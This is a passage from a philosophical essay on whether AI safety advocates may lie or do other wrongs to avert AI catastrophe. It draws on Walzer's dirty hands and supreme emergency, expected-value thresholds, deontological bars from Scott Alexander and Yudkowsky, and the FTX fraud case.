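The Canadian philosopher Kai Nielsen called dirty hands "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his view, the politician in Walzer's story has to choose between two evils and should choose the lesser. He will feel guilty afterwards, as a decent person would, but he isn't guilty. Blattberg (2018), in *Dirty Hands*, counts Nielsen among the "monists", who think that values ultimately fit together, so every moral dilemma has a clean solution in principle.

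An absolutist removes the paradox from the opposite direction. If one must never torture, whatever the results, the politician who gives the order simply does wrong, and the one who refuses keeps his hands clean even if the bombs go off. Some absolutists also object to the example itself. Henry Shue, a longstanding opponent of torture, once allowed that it might be permissible in extreme cases, but he later criticised himself for this and called such stories a retreat into "dreamland". Walzer's politician isn't certain that he has the right man, and he can't know whether the man will tell the truth under torture.

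Both objections assume that an act must be either right or wrong, and defenders of dirty hands have tried to answer them in several ways. Some say that morality bears on every decision but can be overridden. On this view, saving a community may be so necessary that a leader should do it even by morally wrong means. Coady thinks this makes the idea of dirty hands coherent but possibly false. He cites Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner in Belsen, who recorded a debate in which a fellow prisoner argued that the need to survive had replaced morality in the camp. She understood the argument but rejected it, because accepting it would have meant betraying her principles to save her life.

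Others appeal to the special duties of political office, which might require a leader to protect the community by means forbidden to everyone else. But Coady points out that in other professions, an emergency puts ordinary duties, such as saving a life, before professional ones. In the American *Tarasoff* case, a university counsellor learned from a client that he planned to kill a woman. The counsellor told the police, who took no further action, and the client killed her. A court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family despite his duty of confidentiality. Dirty hands would instead put the duties of office before the ordinary prohibition on torture. Most AI safety advocates couldn't use this defence anyway, because they hold no political office.

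The most promising reply is that "right" and "wrong" can answer different questions about the same act. The philosopher Michael Stocker argues that some moral judgements of an act don't tell anyone what to do. Whether the politician should give the order is a question about what to do, and it needs a single answer. What he has done to the prisoner is a separate question, and he may have wronged the prisoner terribly. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, similarly argues that an outweighed reason doesn't disappear. Even someone who punishes a wrongdoer justly has made a person suffer, and that suffering still counts.

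Suppose you promise to drive a friend to the airport, but you stop to help someone injured in a crash and she misses her flight. You did the right thing, but you owe her an apology and perhaps the price of a ticket. Nielsen could accept this without calling you guilty, because people can owe compensation for harm they were right to cause. The prisoner's complaint is harder for him to explain away, because the prisoner can reasonably resent what the politician did to him, and money wouldn't settle it. The same is true, to a much smaller degree, of a supporter who trusted the candidate not to sell school contracts. Stephen de Wijze, a defender of Walzer quoted in Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, denies that guilt in such cases is "a vestige of primitive moral sensibility". He thinks people feel it because morality really does make conflicting demands. Walzer's position seems stronger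 than Nielsen's as long as the victim has a complaint that the good result doesn't answer.

Dirty hands also differ in this way from threshold deontology, which holds that a person who breaks a prohibition once the stakes pass the threshold may feel regret but has done nothing wrong. The campaign director who endorsed the senator's grant would have nothing more to do if she had only crossed a threshold, but if she has dirty hands, she still owes something to the people she wronged, such as the members who trusted her endorsement or the better company that lost the money.

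### Glory, anguish and punishment

If the guilt is real, what should happen to the guilty person? Walzer compares three traditions, which he associates with Machiavelli, Weber and the French writer Albert Camus.

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official who wrote *The Prince*, taught that good people who enter politics must learn "how not to be good", because they compete with many who aren't. The founder of a state may have to murder his brother, as Romulus did, or lie to the people, as the Roman king Numa did. Machiavelli wrote that "when the act accuses, the result excuses". Walzer points out that if good results justified the crime, as people often take this to mean, the founder would only need to learn a more roundabout way of being good. Machiavelli judged political success by results but still called cruelty bad. He offered the successful founder glory, but mentioned no penalty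 and never described what such a man thinks of himself.

Blattberg argues that Walzer has misread Machiavelli. In his view, Machiavelli wrote nothing about anguish because he saw little to be anguished about. On this reading, Machiavelli didn't believe in dirty hands, because he thought the vices a prince needs only appear to be vices, and he told the prince he "need not worry so much" about them.

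Weber's politician uses violence knowing that he may lose his soul, and he goes on suffering for it. Walzer admires this but distrusts the "suffering servant" who lies, sends others to their deaths, and says that nobody can know how much he suffers. Nobody can, because he alone decides how much to suffer. Walzer suspects such people of masochism or hypocrisy, and thinks the suspicion is often wrong but not always. He wants the suffering to be visible to others because, like punishment, it confirms that certain acts are wrong. He also wants other people to limit it. "We don't want to be ruled by men who have lost their souls", he wrote, presumably because a ruler who thinks he is already damned has less reason to avoid the next crime.

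In Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, terrorists in tsarist Russia kill for their cause and accept execution for it. Their deaths atone for the killing, and they die happy. Walzer finds this extreme but likes the doctrine behind it, which he traces to the Catholic Church. A politician with dirty hands has committed a definite crime and should serve a definite penalty, after which his hands are as clean as human hands can be. Walzer compares this to civil disobedience, in which people break a law on moral grounds and accept the punishment. But while the state punishes civil disobedience, hardly anyone punishes a politician who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state, and Walzer could think of no authority to do it except a priest hearing confession.

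Walzer still preferred this tradition, because anyone who tries to imagine a fitting penalty has to look closely at the crime. Politicians are never certain that a wrong is the best way to get the result they want, and the rest of us don't want them to commit it too quickly or too often. With no one to impose the penalty, Walzer could suggest only that people keep restating the rules and try to deny power and glory to the greatest liars.

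Critics have found the penalty hard to justify. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels object that someone who did what he had to do doesn't deserve blame for it. Coady thinks it would be hypocritical for citizens to enjoy the result while shaming the person who achieved it. Walzer admitted that those who penalize the politician get their own hands dirty and must then accept a penalty too, and Coady doubts that this would ever end.

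Some other ways of making amends don't need a judge. De Wijze argues that leaders and citizens together owe the victims restitution, perhaps through higher taxes. Coady thinks that anyone who pleads necessity must also try to change the circumstances that made the wrong necessary. The campaign director could push for rules against trading endorsements for votes. An insider who says that competition forces his company to take risks could campaign for an agreement to end the race. If he never does, it is harder to believe that necessity was his real reason.

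Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, raises the different worry that the theory flatters the people it excuses, because it presents leaders who commit necessary wrongs as courageous public servants who ruin themselves for everyone else. He argues that a responsible leader would strongly resist any suggestion that a grave act of violence is necessary, so a theory that weakens this resistance will tend to produce irresponsible leaders. He doesn't claim that such acts are never right, and he is writing about violence by people in high office. But the temptation is surely at least as strong for people who believe they are trying to save everyone alive.

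Camus's assassins die happy, so the penalty itself may partly attract some people. It is probably safer if others decide the penalty. A campaigner who blocks the entrance to an AI laboratory and waits for the police leaves her sentence to a court. Like Walzer's suffering servant, a lobbyist who misleads a legislator and confesses only to his diary has no one else to decide his penalty.

### Does an advocate resemble a politician?

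Walzer accepted that people can get dirty hands in private life too, and sometimes should. But he thought politics raises the problem most dramatically, because politicians rule over other people, use violence against them, and claim to act for them while also serving themselves.

Advocates share the mixed motives of Walzer's politician. He hustles and lies for the public's benefit, or so he claims, but success also brings him power and glory, so the public suspects that he does it for himself. An AI safety advocate claims to act for all of humanity, but success may also bring her a salary, a reputation, a popular book or the attention of ministers. An employee of an AI company may also own shares in it. This doesn't show that advocates are insincere, but like the candidate who wonders whether he wants the deal for the campaign or for himself, they have reason to doubt their own judgement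 when a useful act also benefits them.

Unlike advocates, politicians also act in the public's name. Some philosophers, including David Archard and Martin Hollis, argue that democratic citizens share their leaders' guilt because they authorised them to govern. Coady doubts that this authorisation extends to terrible acts, since someone who hires a debt collector doesn't authorise him to torture people with large debts. Advocates don't have even this disputed authorisation, so the public shares no guilt for what they do. The public could also blame them without hypocrisy, as long as it hadn't asked them to do wrong, which removes one of the main objections to Walzer's penalty. An advocate who does wrong for humanity's sake therefore bears a larger share of the guilt than a minister would.

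Whether advocates rule over anyone depends on their job. Walzer's politician taxes, licenses and forbids, and takes risks for the public good that endanger some people. Nate Soares can't do this, and neither can Yoshua Bengio as an adviser. An official who drafts a directive cutting off foreign nationals' access to an AI model does rule over them. The chief executive of an AI company falls in between. Dario Amodei can't forbid the public to do anything, but by his own account of the risks, his company's work endangers people who never agreed to it. Walzer feared people who seek such power every day, and he called their confidence in their own judgement presumptuous. His criticism fits Amodei at least as well as it fits most ministers, but it fits Amodei's junior staff much less.

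Violence is the kind of dirty hands that least resembles what advocates do. Walzer thought Weber might have overemphasised it, because people who complain about politicians usually have a liar in mind, not a murderer. A campaigner who lies to the public fits that complaint as well as a lying candidate does.

Zaibert thinks the comparison with politicians is irrelevant. People outside politics can also act for others, be vain and be dangerous, and he doubts anyone can live a recognisably human life with clean hands. He describes two men whom the Nazis put in charge of Jewish ghettos in occupied Poland. Chaim Rumkowski, in Lodz, helped to deport people to places he had reason to believe were even worse, because he thought this would save others. Adam Czerniakow, in Warsaw, killed himself when the Nazis ordered him to help deport children. Zaibert doesn't say whose conduct was less bad. Both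 men were prisoners, and he doesn't think either was a politician, but they faced choices as terrible as any politician's. Demetris Tillyris goes further in *Dirty hands as a ‘weapon of the weak’* (2023), arguing that some everyday resistance by people without power works through subterfuge, betrayal and complicity.

These arguments show that advocates can get dirty hands without holding office, but not that they are right to do so as often as politicians are. Walzer's candidate made a commitment to his supporters by running, and his politician in the colonial war has a duty to protect the people in the apartment buildings. If either keeps his hands clean, he fails people who were relying on him. A campaigner who refuses a corrupt deal may disappoint her donors and lose a good law, but nobody had entrusted her with their safety. Politicians often argue that they have no right to keep their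 hands clean, and that argument would be weaker coming from most advocates.

### Refusing the position

In both of Walzer's examples, the person chose to be in that position. Walzer thought people who haven't entered politics probably have a right to avoid, if they can, positions in which they might have to do terrible things. He compared it to the legal right not to incriminate oneself, and thought good people would be in no hurry to give it up. But they may sometimes have reasons to, perhaps including their reasons for entering politics.

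Zaibert denies that this right exists. If someone has no good reason to take a position in which she may do terrible things, she has something like a duty to stay out of it. If taking it is the best or only way to prevent something worse, she has something like a duty to take it. Either way, she isn't free to choose in the way she is free to sell or keep her car. He also finds the comparison with the right against self-incrimination weak, because that right exists to protect individuals against the far greater power of the state.

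His argument works best when the good reason is obvious. An advocate with an offer from an AI company usually can't tell whether her joining would prevent anything. The company might hire someone equally careful, or she might do as much good at a university or in a government institute. When several courses look about equally promising, the danger of having to do something terrible is a respectable reason to turn one down. Walzer's right holds in such cases, but not for someone who knew that only she could prevent a catastrophe.

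Walzer was much harder on people who accept a position and then won't do what it requires. He thought a candidate who didn't want to get his hands dirty should have stayed at home. For an advocate, this means the time to refuse is mostly before she starts. She can ask the people who held the job before her what they had to do, decide which of those things she wouldn't do, and tell her employer. If the employer won't accept her conditions, she has learned something useful about the job. If the job changes later, she can still resign, usually with less harm to others than a minister who walks out during a bombing campaign. But if her colleagues depend on her to keep a dangerous system under control, she would have to make sure someone else could do it before she left.

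## Is the risk of AI catastrophe an emergency that permits wrongdoing?

In 1973 Walzer thought politicians were often right to get their hands dirty, sometimes with little at stake, as in his ward boss example. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he defended a much worse wrong, but only in the rare case where a whole people might not survive. Many AI safety advocates believe all of humanity is now in that position. If they are right, even Walzer's stricter test might permit them to do wrong.

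### The bombing of German cities

Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who used it to describe Britain's position in 1939. Walzer thought Churchill was exaggerating for effect, but he saw a real argument behind the phrase. The argument is that some dangers may be so terrible and so close that they justify acts the rules of war forbid.

His example is the British decision to bomb German cities. In June 1940 the air force's orders still forbade indiscriminate bombing. After the German raid on Coventry in November, commanders told crews simply to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 crews had orders to aim at built-up areas, not docks or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought that bombing working-class districts could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. The campaign killed about 300,000 Germans, most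 of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

Walzer called Britain's bombing of German cities a crime against innocent people, but he still thought it defensible between the summers of 1940 and 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, and he regarded a Nazi victory as immeasurably evil. Britain also had no other way to attack Germany. Its bombers could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so any sustained bombing offensive would have to aim at something the size of a city.

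In July 1942 Churchill himself said that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. On Walzer's account, the emergency that had justified the raids on German cities was over by then, but the raids continued until the spring of 1945, and the great majority of the civilians they killed died after that point.

Walzer doesn't think a person may kill innocent bystanders to save his own life, but he thinks, "not without hesitation and worry", that a government may do it to save its people. He has trouble explaining the difference. It can't just be a matter of numbers, because then large nations would have more right to kill than small ones. He settles on the idea that people can put up with occasional murders, but could not bear the enslavement or slaughter of whole nations.

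In *Emergency Ethics*, a 1988 lecture at the US Air Force Academy, Michael Walzer gave his idea of supreme emergency a more general form. In normal times, individual rights limit what leaders may do. When a community's deepest values and its survival are in imminent danger, a "utilitarianism of extremity" takes over, and leaders may do whatever is necessary to avoid the disaster, as long as they don't cause a worse one. He also came to think that dirty hands are permissible only in such an emergency.

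Other philosophers disagree about where to put the limit. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, denies that any emergency justifies overriding civilian immunity. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds Walzer's threshold too vague and proposes a stricter one. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's version as "tightly cabined". Human extinction would surely be bad enough for anyone who accepts a threshold, so the dispute over AI is mostly about the other conditions.

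### Four conditions

Walzer names two criteria, the seriousness of the danger and its closeness, and insists that neither is enough alone. His discussion of the bombing adds that the wrongful act must have a reasonable chance of averting the danger, and that there must be no other way with such a chance.

If the forecasts are right, AI catastrophe is grave enough. Walzer wrote that the end of a community's way of life would be a greater loss than any imaginable, "except for the destruction of humanity itself". It is less clear that a permanent loss of control would be grave enough if people survived it. Coady objects that Walzer conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life, and points out that conquered peoples have often coped and sometimes flourished. Life under AI systems that people couldn't control might be tolerable or terrible.

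Imminence is harder to establish. In the summer of 1940 the German army had just beaten France and stood on the Channel coast. Paul Christiano sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term", but Evan Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about any five-year period before 2100. Walzer was also wary of people who treat imminence as sufficient justification. He described a back-to-the-wall argument, on which anything is permitted once ordinary methods look hopeless, regardless of how bad defeat would be.

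Advocates can reply that urgency depends on how soon the last chance to act will pass. A doctor who finds a slow-growing tumour that will be inoperable by next month must decide urgently, even if the patient wouldn't die for years. If AI systems will soon be designing their successors, the last chance to act may pass long before anyone is in visible danger. This is a fair account of why imminence matters, but it requires a forecast of when the harm will become unavoidable instead of when it will come, and experts disagree about both.

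Necessity is the condition that advocates are furthest from meeting. Walzer said that anyone with a reasonable chance of succeeding another way must take it. He condemned the atomic bombing of Hiroshima partly because the Americans owed the Japanese "an experiment in negotiation" and never tried one. Honest campaigning for AI safety is still being tried. Employees of the leading companies have called publicly for an international framework, Yoshua Bengio has testified to legislators, and Nate Soares has written a book saying exactly what he believes. An advocate may think all this is going too slowly, but that doesn't show that it can't work.

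Hiroshima also bears on what AI companies say. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, argued that the bomb prevented a much larger slaughter. Walzer replied that the Americans were the ones threatening that slaughter, because they insisted on unconditional surrender. In 1940 the British could say that if they did nothing, the Nazis would do something terrible, whereas Stimson could say only that if the Americans didn't do one terrible thing, they would do another. An executive who cuts corners on safety because the race is dangerous is partly in the British position, because he can't stop his rivals, and partly in Stimson's, because he could stop his own company from adding to the danger.

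It is also hard to show that a wrongful act would work. Walzer's own case is weak here, since he reports that many experts think the war might have ended sooner if the bombers had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries. He also imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s, and said this might have been excusable if it had been likely to stop the mass murder of the Jews, which he thought highly unlikely. A lie told to prevent an AI catastrophe has to persuade people, the persuasion has to change a law, and the law has to reduce the danger even though other countries may ignore it. Somebody may expose the lie at any point.

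Walzer was writing about killing, while most advocates are more likely to consider lying or breaking promises. Coady thinks it is surely acceptable to lie to protect one innocent person from a murderer. That seems right, so small wrongs can be justified by threats much less grave than the death of a community, which Walzer requires. But the murderer case also meets the three conditions that are in dispute for AI: the danger is known and present, no honest answer would protect the victim, and the lie will probably work.

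### When the prohibition never binds

Many advocates would reject applying the conditions one at a time, and would instead multiply the size of the danger by the chance of averting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate could exaggerate a test result to a group of senators. She thinks this has a 2 per cent chance of winning a treaty that would otherwise fail, and that the treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 5. By her estimates, the lie lowers the risk by 2 per cent of 5 percentage points, or 0.1 points, which saves 8 million lives in expectation with 8 billion people alive.

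Suppose a threshold deontologist permits lying to the public when it saves at least 1,000 lives. If he counts expected lives, he must permit any lie that lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in 8 million, since extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Almost everyone who thinks a lie would help thinks it would help more than that. If his threshold for killing an innocent person is a million lives, he must permit a killing that lowers the probability by one in 8,000. If the advocate's lie lowers it by one in 1,000, a killing that did as much good would save 8 million expected lives, eight times the threshold. He still believes in the prohibitions, but they would almost never stop someone who is trying to prevent extinction and thinks breaking them would help.

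Counting future people makes it easier to justify wrongdoing by its expected value. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk, which threatens humanity's entire future, have enormous expected value. He was arguing about what the world should work on and wasn't defending lies, but the same reasoning would assign enormous expected value to a lie that slightly reduced the risk.

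Walzer distrusted such calculations because it is "too easy to juggle the figures". He asked whether the moral wrong of a murder should be counted as eight or twenty-three or seventy-seven, and in what units. In politics and war, he thought, people exaggerate the benefits to themselves and understate the harm to the other side. His complaint is reasonable, but here the threshold fails even when the advocate's figures are honest. On this way of counting, the only remaining objections to her lie are that her figures may be wrong and that the lie may raise the risk.

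### High probability, imminence and public office

One solution is to require a high probability as well as a large number of lives. Walzer compared a supreme emergency to a capital trial, in which a jury looks for overwhelming certainty, not a 51 per cent chance of guilt. He also warned against leaders who are "too easily overwhelmed". He didn't demand certainty that bombing German cities would work, but he supposed that without it the chance of defeating Germany would be "radically reduced". The advocate's lie falls far short of this standard, because it has only a one in a thousand chance of making the difference between survival and extinction.

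A consequentialist will find this rule arbitrary. It might allow the advocate to tell a lie that was certain to save 8 million people, such as a false story that got them out of the way of a flood, but not a lie with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 8 billion. The expected number of lives saved is the same. The rule makes more sense from the perspective of the people she deceives. After the flood, she can tell them that the lie saved 8 million lives, but in the other case she will almost certainly have deceived them for nothing.

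She might also argue that her lie is part of a larger effort. Walzer judged the bombing as a policy, and no single bomber crew could have claimed to be saving Britain. If fifty advocates each told a lie like hers, they might together make the treaty likely. But they would then have to defend the whole campaign of deception, including the much greater chance of discovery. The requirement of a high probability applies only to wrongdoing, so an advocate can still spend her whole life working honestly on a 2 per cent risk.

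A rule that permits wrongdoing only when catastrophe is imminent would exclude most of what advocates might want to do now. But if the danger develops as many of them expect, a misleading speech to senators will come too late to help once a dangerous system is about to escape control. The rule might then allow deception only when it had become useless. Imminence is better understood as a check on necessity, because there is usually time to try something honest while the danger is years away.

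The exemption could instead apply only to people who hold public responsibility. Walzer thought that political leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law but can't sacrifice their countrymen, and he said of protecting the community, "That is what political leaders are for". Leaders also answer to the public, which can vote them out but can't vote out an advocate. British voters removed Churchill in July 1945, though not because of the bombing.

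Coady doubts that holding office can matter this much, since peoples without a state can face extermination too. Walzer came to concede, reluctantly, that terrorism by such a group might be justified against genocide. If so, an advocate could say that all of humanity is a people without a government. But others could say the same. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the exemption has to be neutral, so that a country's enemies could use it as well. Someone who sincerely believed that a pause would hand the world to a dictatorship could claim an emergency that permitted lying to stop it. Both sides would then be lying to the public in the belief that they were saving it.

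Advocates may also be poorly placed to speak for humanity. *Democratising Risk* criticises the leading approach to studying existential risk for building on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings, and longtermists give great weight to people in the distant future. The criticism counts against letting a small group with unusual values decide which wrongs the danger permits. It doesn't show that the danger is unreal, since almost everyone wants to avoid extinction whatever they think of these ideas.

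Restricting the exemption to officials is a sensible safeguard, but a minister who counts expected lives will still find that every threshold is passed, just as the advocate does, and she can do more damage. Of the three proposals, only the demand for a high probability changes the calculation. A threshold deontologist who wants the prohibition on lying to have any force when extinction is at stake probably has to accept that demand.

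### An emergency that lasts for years

Britain's emergency lasted two years, but the danger from AI could last for decades, and an advocate who may lie because of it today will have the same excuse next year. Permission that never ends is a separate rule for people who believe in the danger rather than an exception, and it would give everyone else good reason to stop trusting them. Permission can also outlast an emergency that does end. Britain kept bombing cities after its emergency was over because a large organisation existed to do so and its commander, Arthur Harris, kept finding reasons to continue.

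One reply is that a danger may be real however long it lasts. Walzer accepted this about nuclear weapons. He thought it immoral for a state to threaten to kill millions of civilians, but he couldn't see what else a state facing a nuclear-armed enemy could do, and he concluded that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". It would be strange to say that the threat of nuclear war stopped being an emergency after enough years, while the missiles were still there.

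But he didn't think this permanent emergency permitted everything. Deterrence was tolerable partly because it was bloodless, and the people under threat went on leading normal lives. If governments had needed to kill millions of people from time to time to keep their threats believable, he thought, nobody would have accepted it for long. He also denied that the prospect of nuclear war permitted soldiers to act wickedly in conventional wars. An advocate who deceives the public for years does wrong every time she repeats the lie, whereas a government that practises deterrence makes a threat it hopes never to carry out.

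Walzer added that supreme emergency is "never a stable position", and that those who rely on it must look for ways out and even take risks to find them. For AI safety advocates, this would mean accepting some risk that honest methods will fail, for example by telling senators that a test result was ambiguous when this might lead them to vote the wrong way. Anyone who claims an emergency should also be able to say what would end it, such as a treaty, a reliable way of testing AI systems, or several years of failed forecasts, because otherwise they are asking for permanent permission to do wrong.

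Even when an emergency ends on time, what people did in response may be impossible to undo. The physicists who had urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb lost their reason for it in late 1944, when the fear of a German bomb lifted, but by then the work was largely finished and politicians controlled it. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would never have lifted a finger". Likewise, if an advocate won emergency powers for a government by exaggerating a test result and the danger turned out to be small, she couldn't make the government give the powers back, even if she confessed to the lie.

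## Should some rules hold whatever an advocate calculates?

If an advocate may break a moral rule only when success is highly probable, she still has to estimate the probability herself. Many AI safety advocates think that for some acts she shouldn't make the estimate. They call a rule against such an act a deontological bar, which one should not break even when doing so seems to have better results.

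In *What Deontological Bars?*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to work out where these rules come from. He starts from people he calls constraint consequentialists, who try to improve the world except where this means breaking a hard-and-fast rule. His clearest example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A bad leader can cause many thousands of deaths, and every leader has armed opponents who think killing that leader would save lives on balance. If all these people acted, the country would fall apart or become a security state.

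Alexander draws two reasons for the rule from this example. The first is that the assassin is probably wrong about the results, since he expects a better government and may get chaos or tyranny. The second applies even to an assassin who is right. Far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are, so he should suspect that he is mistaken about himself. Even if he isn't, he should refrain, because everyone who wrongly thinks they are a brilliant forecaster would use the same exception.

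### The charges on each side

Alexander wrote the essay because two groups of advocates each suspect the other of violating a bar. Some advocates of a pause think there may be a bar against supporting AI companies. Suppose one company's product has a 90 per cent chance of ending the world and a rival's has an 80 per cent chance of taking it over. Helping the rival might reduce the danger, but it looks like endorsing something evil. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would be slightly better off, but applying for the job is still repellent.

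The comparison is unfair to the companies in some ways. A camp exists to harm its prisoners, and the guard would harm them with his own hands. An AI company may never harm anyone, and a researcher there may spend her days looking for faults. She might compare herself to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the companies haven't asked for the public's. The guard can also say that his presence doesn't make the camp grow faster, an excuse the researcher lacks.

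People who work with AI companies suspect that ethical rules forbid some kinds of mass activism. Arguments that persuade readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, won't win national elections. Campaigners would have to train TikTok influencers, chant slogans outside company offices and work with allies they dislike. Campaigners would also have little control over who joined them, and Alexander says that peaceful groups already spend inordinate effort keeping violent people out.

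### Three attempts at a test

To judge these charges, Alexander looks for a general test of what a bar forbids. He begins with Immanuel Kant's idea that you should act as if your maxim would become a general law. This rules out assassination. But it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, because there would be no wars if every country did so. If Ukraine did it alone, the result would be a disaster.

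Alexander then tries the rule that you shouldn't be the first to break a norm that generally works. Other countries have armies, so Ukraine may have one too, while the norm against assassination mostly holds, so nobody may be the first to break it. But people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has stopped working. Alexander doesn't think the attempts on President Trump's life entitle Republicans to retaliate, for example, but he expects that some paranoid person will think so. The rule also fails in a case from his own work, where he wonders whether he could exaggerate the merits of a very effective charity to win it more donations. Mild misinformation is so common online that no working norm forbids it, so the rule would allow the exaggeration, yet he is sure he shouldn't do it.

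Alexander's final version of the rule forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that an enemy would break it to defeat you while you kept it. Under this rule Ukraine can keep its army, but Alexander can't mislead his readers, because other bloggers' exaggerations don't ruin him. He admits that the exception is vague. If honesty lost him 10 per cent of his subscribers, or lost his political causes 10 per cent of their votes, he thinks he would still have to be honest, but he can't say how large a loss would justify an exception.

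He concludes that neither camp is currently breaking a norm. So many people work for AI companies, and so much money supports those companies, that no norm against working for them survives. Mass politics is even more common. He still thinks it would be bad for a pause movement to become as unscrupulous as the worst existing movements, even though this would break no norm. He wonders whether the limit is to be no worse than average or no worse than one's direct opponents. He ends by joking that the early Christians did the right thing in every case, even if it meant disarming alone, and kept getting away with it.

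The verdict on the companies is weaker than it looks because it relies on the norm already being broken, an excuse Alexander refused to accept for misleading blog posts. He notices that the same excuse would let someone take the guard's job. His final version does better. The guard can't claim an exception, because no enemy defeats him if he refuses. An insider can still argue that if careful people stay away, careless companies will win the race. But that argument holds only if her forecast about the race is right, and the point of a prohibition was to avoid relying on such forecasts. Every company in the race can also make the same argument about its rivals.

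### Whose beliefs count?

In *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, another writer replied that neither bar makes sense without the beliefs of the person acting. Nobody objects to supporting a company that uses AI to help puppies. The objection to supporting a leading AI company assumes that the company may well cause something like extinction, so only someone who believes this breaks the bar by supporting it. Likewise, a campaigner breaks a bar on dishonest or violent activism only if he intends such activism or thinks his campaign is likely to lead to it, though he doesn't have to think it is wrong. The writer argues that a bar that ignored beliefs would be consequentialism in disguise, because only the real size of the risk would matter. On this view, someone who thinks an insider has misjudged the risk should tell her so rather than accuse her of breaking a rule that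 applies only to people who share the accuser's beliefs.

Commenters objected that rules are useful because people with different beliefs follow them, even when they think the rule gives the wrong answer in a particular case. "Thou shalt not kill" can hold a community together because it is short and has no clauses about what the killer thought. The writer answered that ordinary prohibitions already depend on belief, since a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false.

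The answer is right about lying, but it confuses two kinds of belief. A rule can depend on what someone thinks she is doing, but not on whether she thinks it will turn out well, or it would never stop anyone who wanted to break it. For example, a rule against killing still applies to an assassin who sincerely expects peace to follow, because he intends to kill a man.

The belief-based bar would also require Evan Hubinger, who thinks the danger is real, to leave Anthropic, while a colleague who thinks the danger is nonsense could stay. If everyone obeyed, AI companies would lose the employees who worry most. This doesn't prove that there is no such bar, since a rule against taking part in something needn't improve the thing itself. But it is a serious drawback, and the bar also gives people a motive not to look at the evidence. A sensible version would also cover those who could easily have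 found out about the danger.

### Corrupted hardware

Alexander's assassin might be wrong in either direction, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and Nate Soares's co-author, had argued earlier that people err mostly in their own favour. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that humans evolved to think themselves morally better than the corrupt people in charge, and to become corrupt once they replace them. On his account, the rebel sincerely believes he is acting for the tribe, and the pattern persists because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. This evolutionary explanation is plausible but not established, though history contains plenty of such rebels.

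Yudkowsky calls the human mind "corrupted hardware", so a person's feeling that it would be right to seize power is poor evidence that it would be. He therefore proposes a rule that sounds absurd: for the good of the tribe, you should not cheat to seize power even when it would benefit the tribe. He words it this way deliberately, because if the rule covered only acts that *seem* beneficial, people would reply that their own act really is beneficial.

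Philosophers often stipulate away the uncertainty. In a standard example, a runaway train will certainly kill five people unless you push one person in front of it. Yudkowsky considers replying that no human can ever be so certain, but he thinks this is a dodge, because the world does force such choices on people. Any legal system, for instance, accepts that it will imprison some innocent people in order to catch the guilty. He says he follows the prohibitions without thinking them right in themselves. His argument is still consequentialist, but he applies it to the choice of how to think. A well-designed AI with accurate estimates and no tendency to be corrupted by power might rightly push the person, but human beings shouldn't reason that way, because the results are awful when they do.

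Walzer complained that useful guilt works best on people who don't know the theory behind it. Knowing the reason for Yudkowsky's rule doesn't weaken it. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before she starts drinking knows why she did it, and saying at midnight that she feels fine won't get them back. His argument is strongest against plans that would make an advocate rich, famous or powerful. It gives her less reason to distrust a plan that will make her lose her job.

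### FTX

Advocates' usual example of such corruption is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away nearly all his fortune. He was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and he funded work on AI safety. At his trial in New York, prosecutors showed that billions of dollars of customers' deposits went to his trading firm, Alameda Research, which spent the money on investments, debts, political donations and property. Bankman-Fried testified that he had made mistakes but hadn't defrauded anyone. The jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

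The verdict established that he had knowingly deceived people about their money, but the jury didn't need to decide whether he stole for the sake of charity. The best evidence that he did comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and testified for the prosecution after pleading guilty. She said he called himself a utilitarian, the best-known kind of consequentialist, and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted with that. Other motives are just as plausible. He enjoyed fame and access to politicians, and in the summer of 2022 Alameda needed cash to repay its lenders. Days after the collapse he told a reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

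FTX is weak evidence about what consequentialism does to people, since plenty of people steal without any philosophy. It is better evidence for having a rule. Following the rule "Don't take customers' deposits" would have protected the customers whatever Sam Bankman-Fried was thinking, and it would not have required a forecast.

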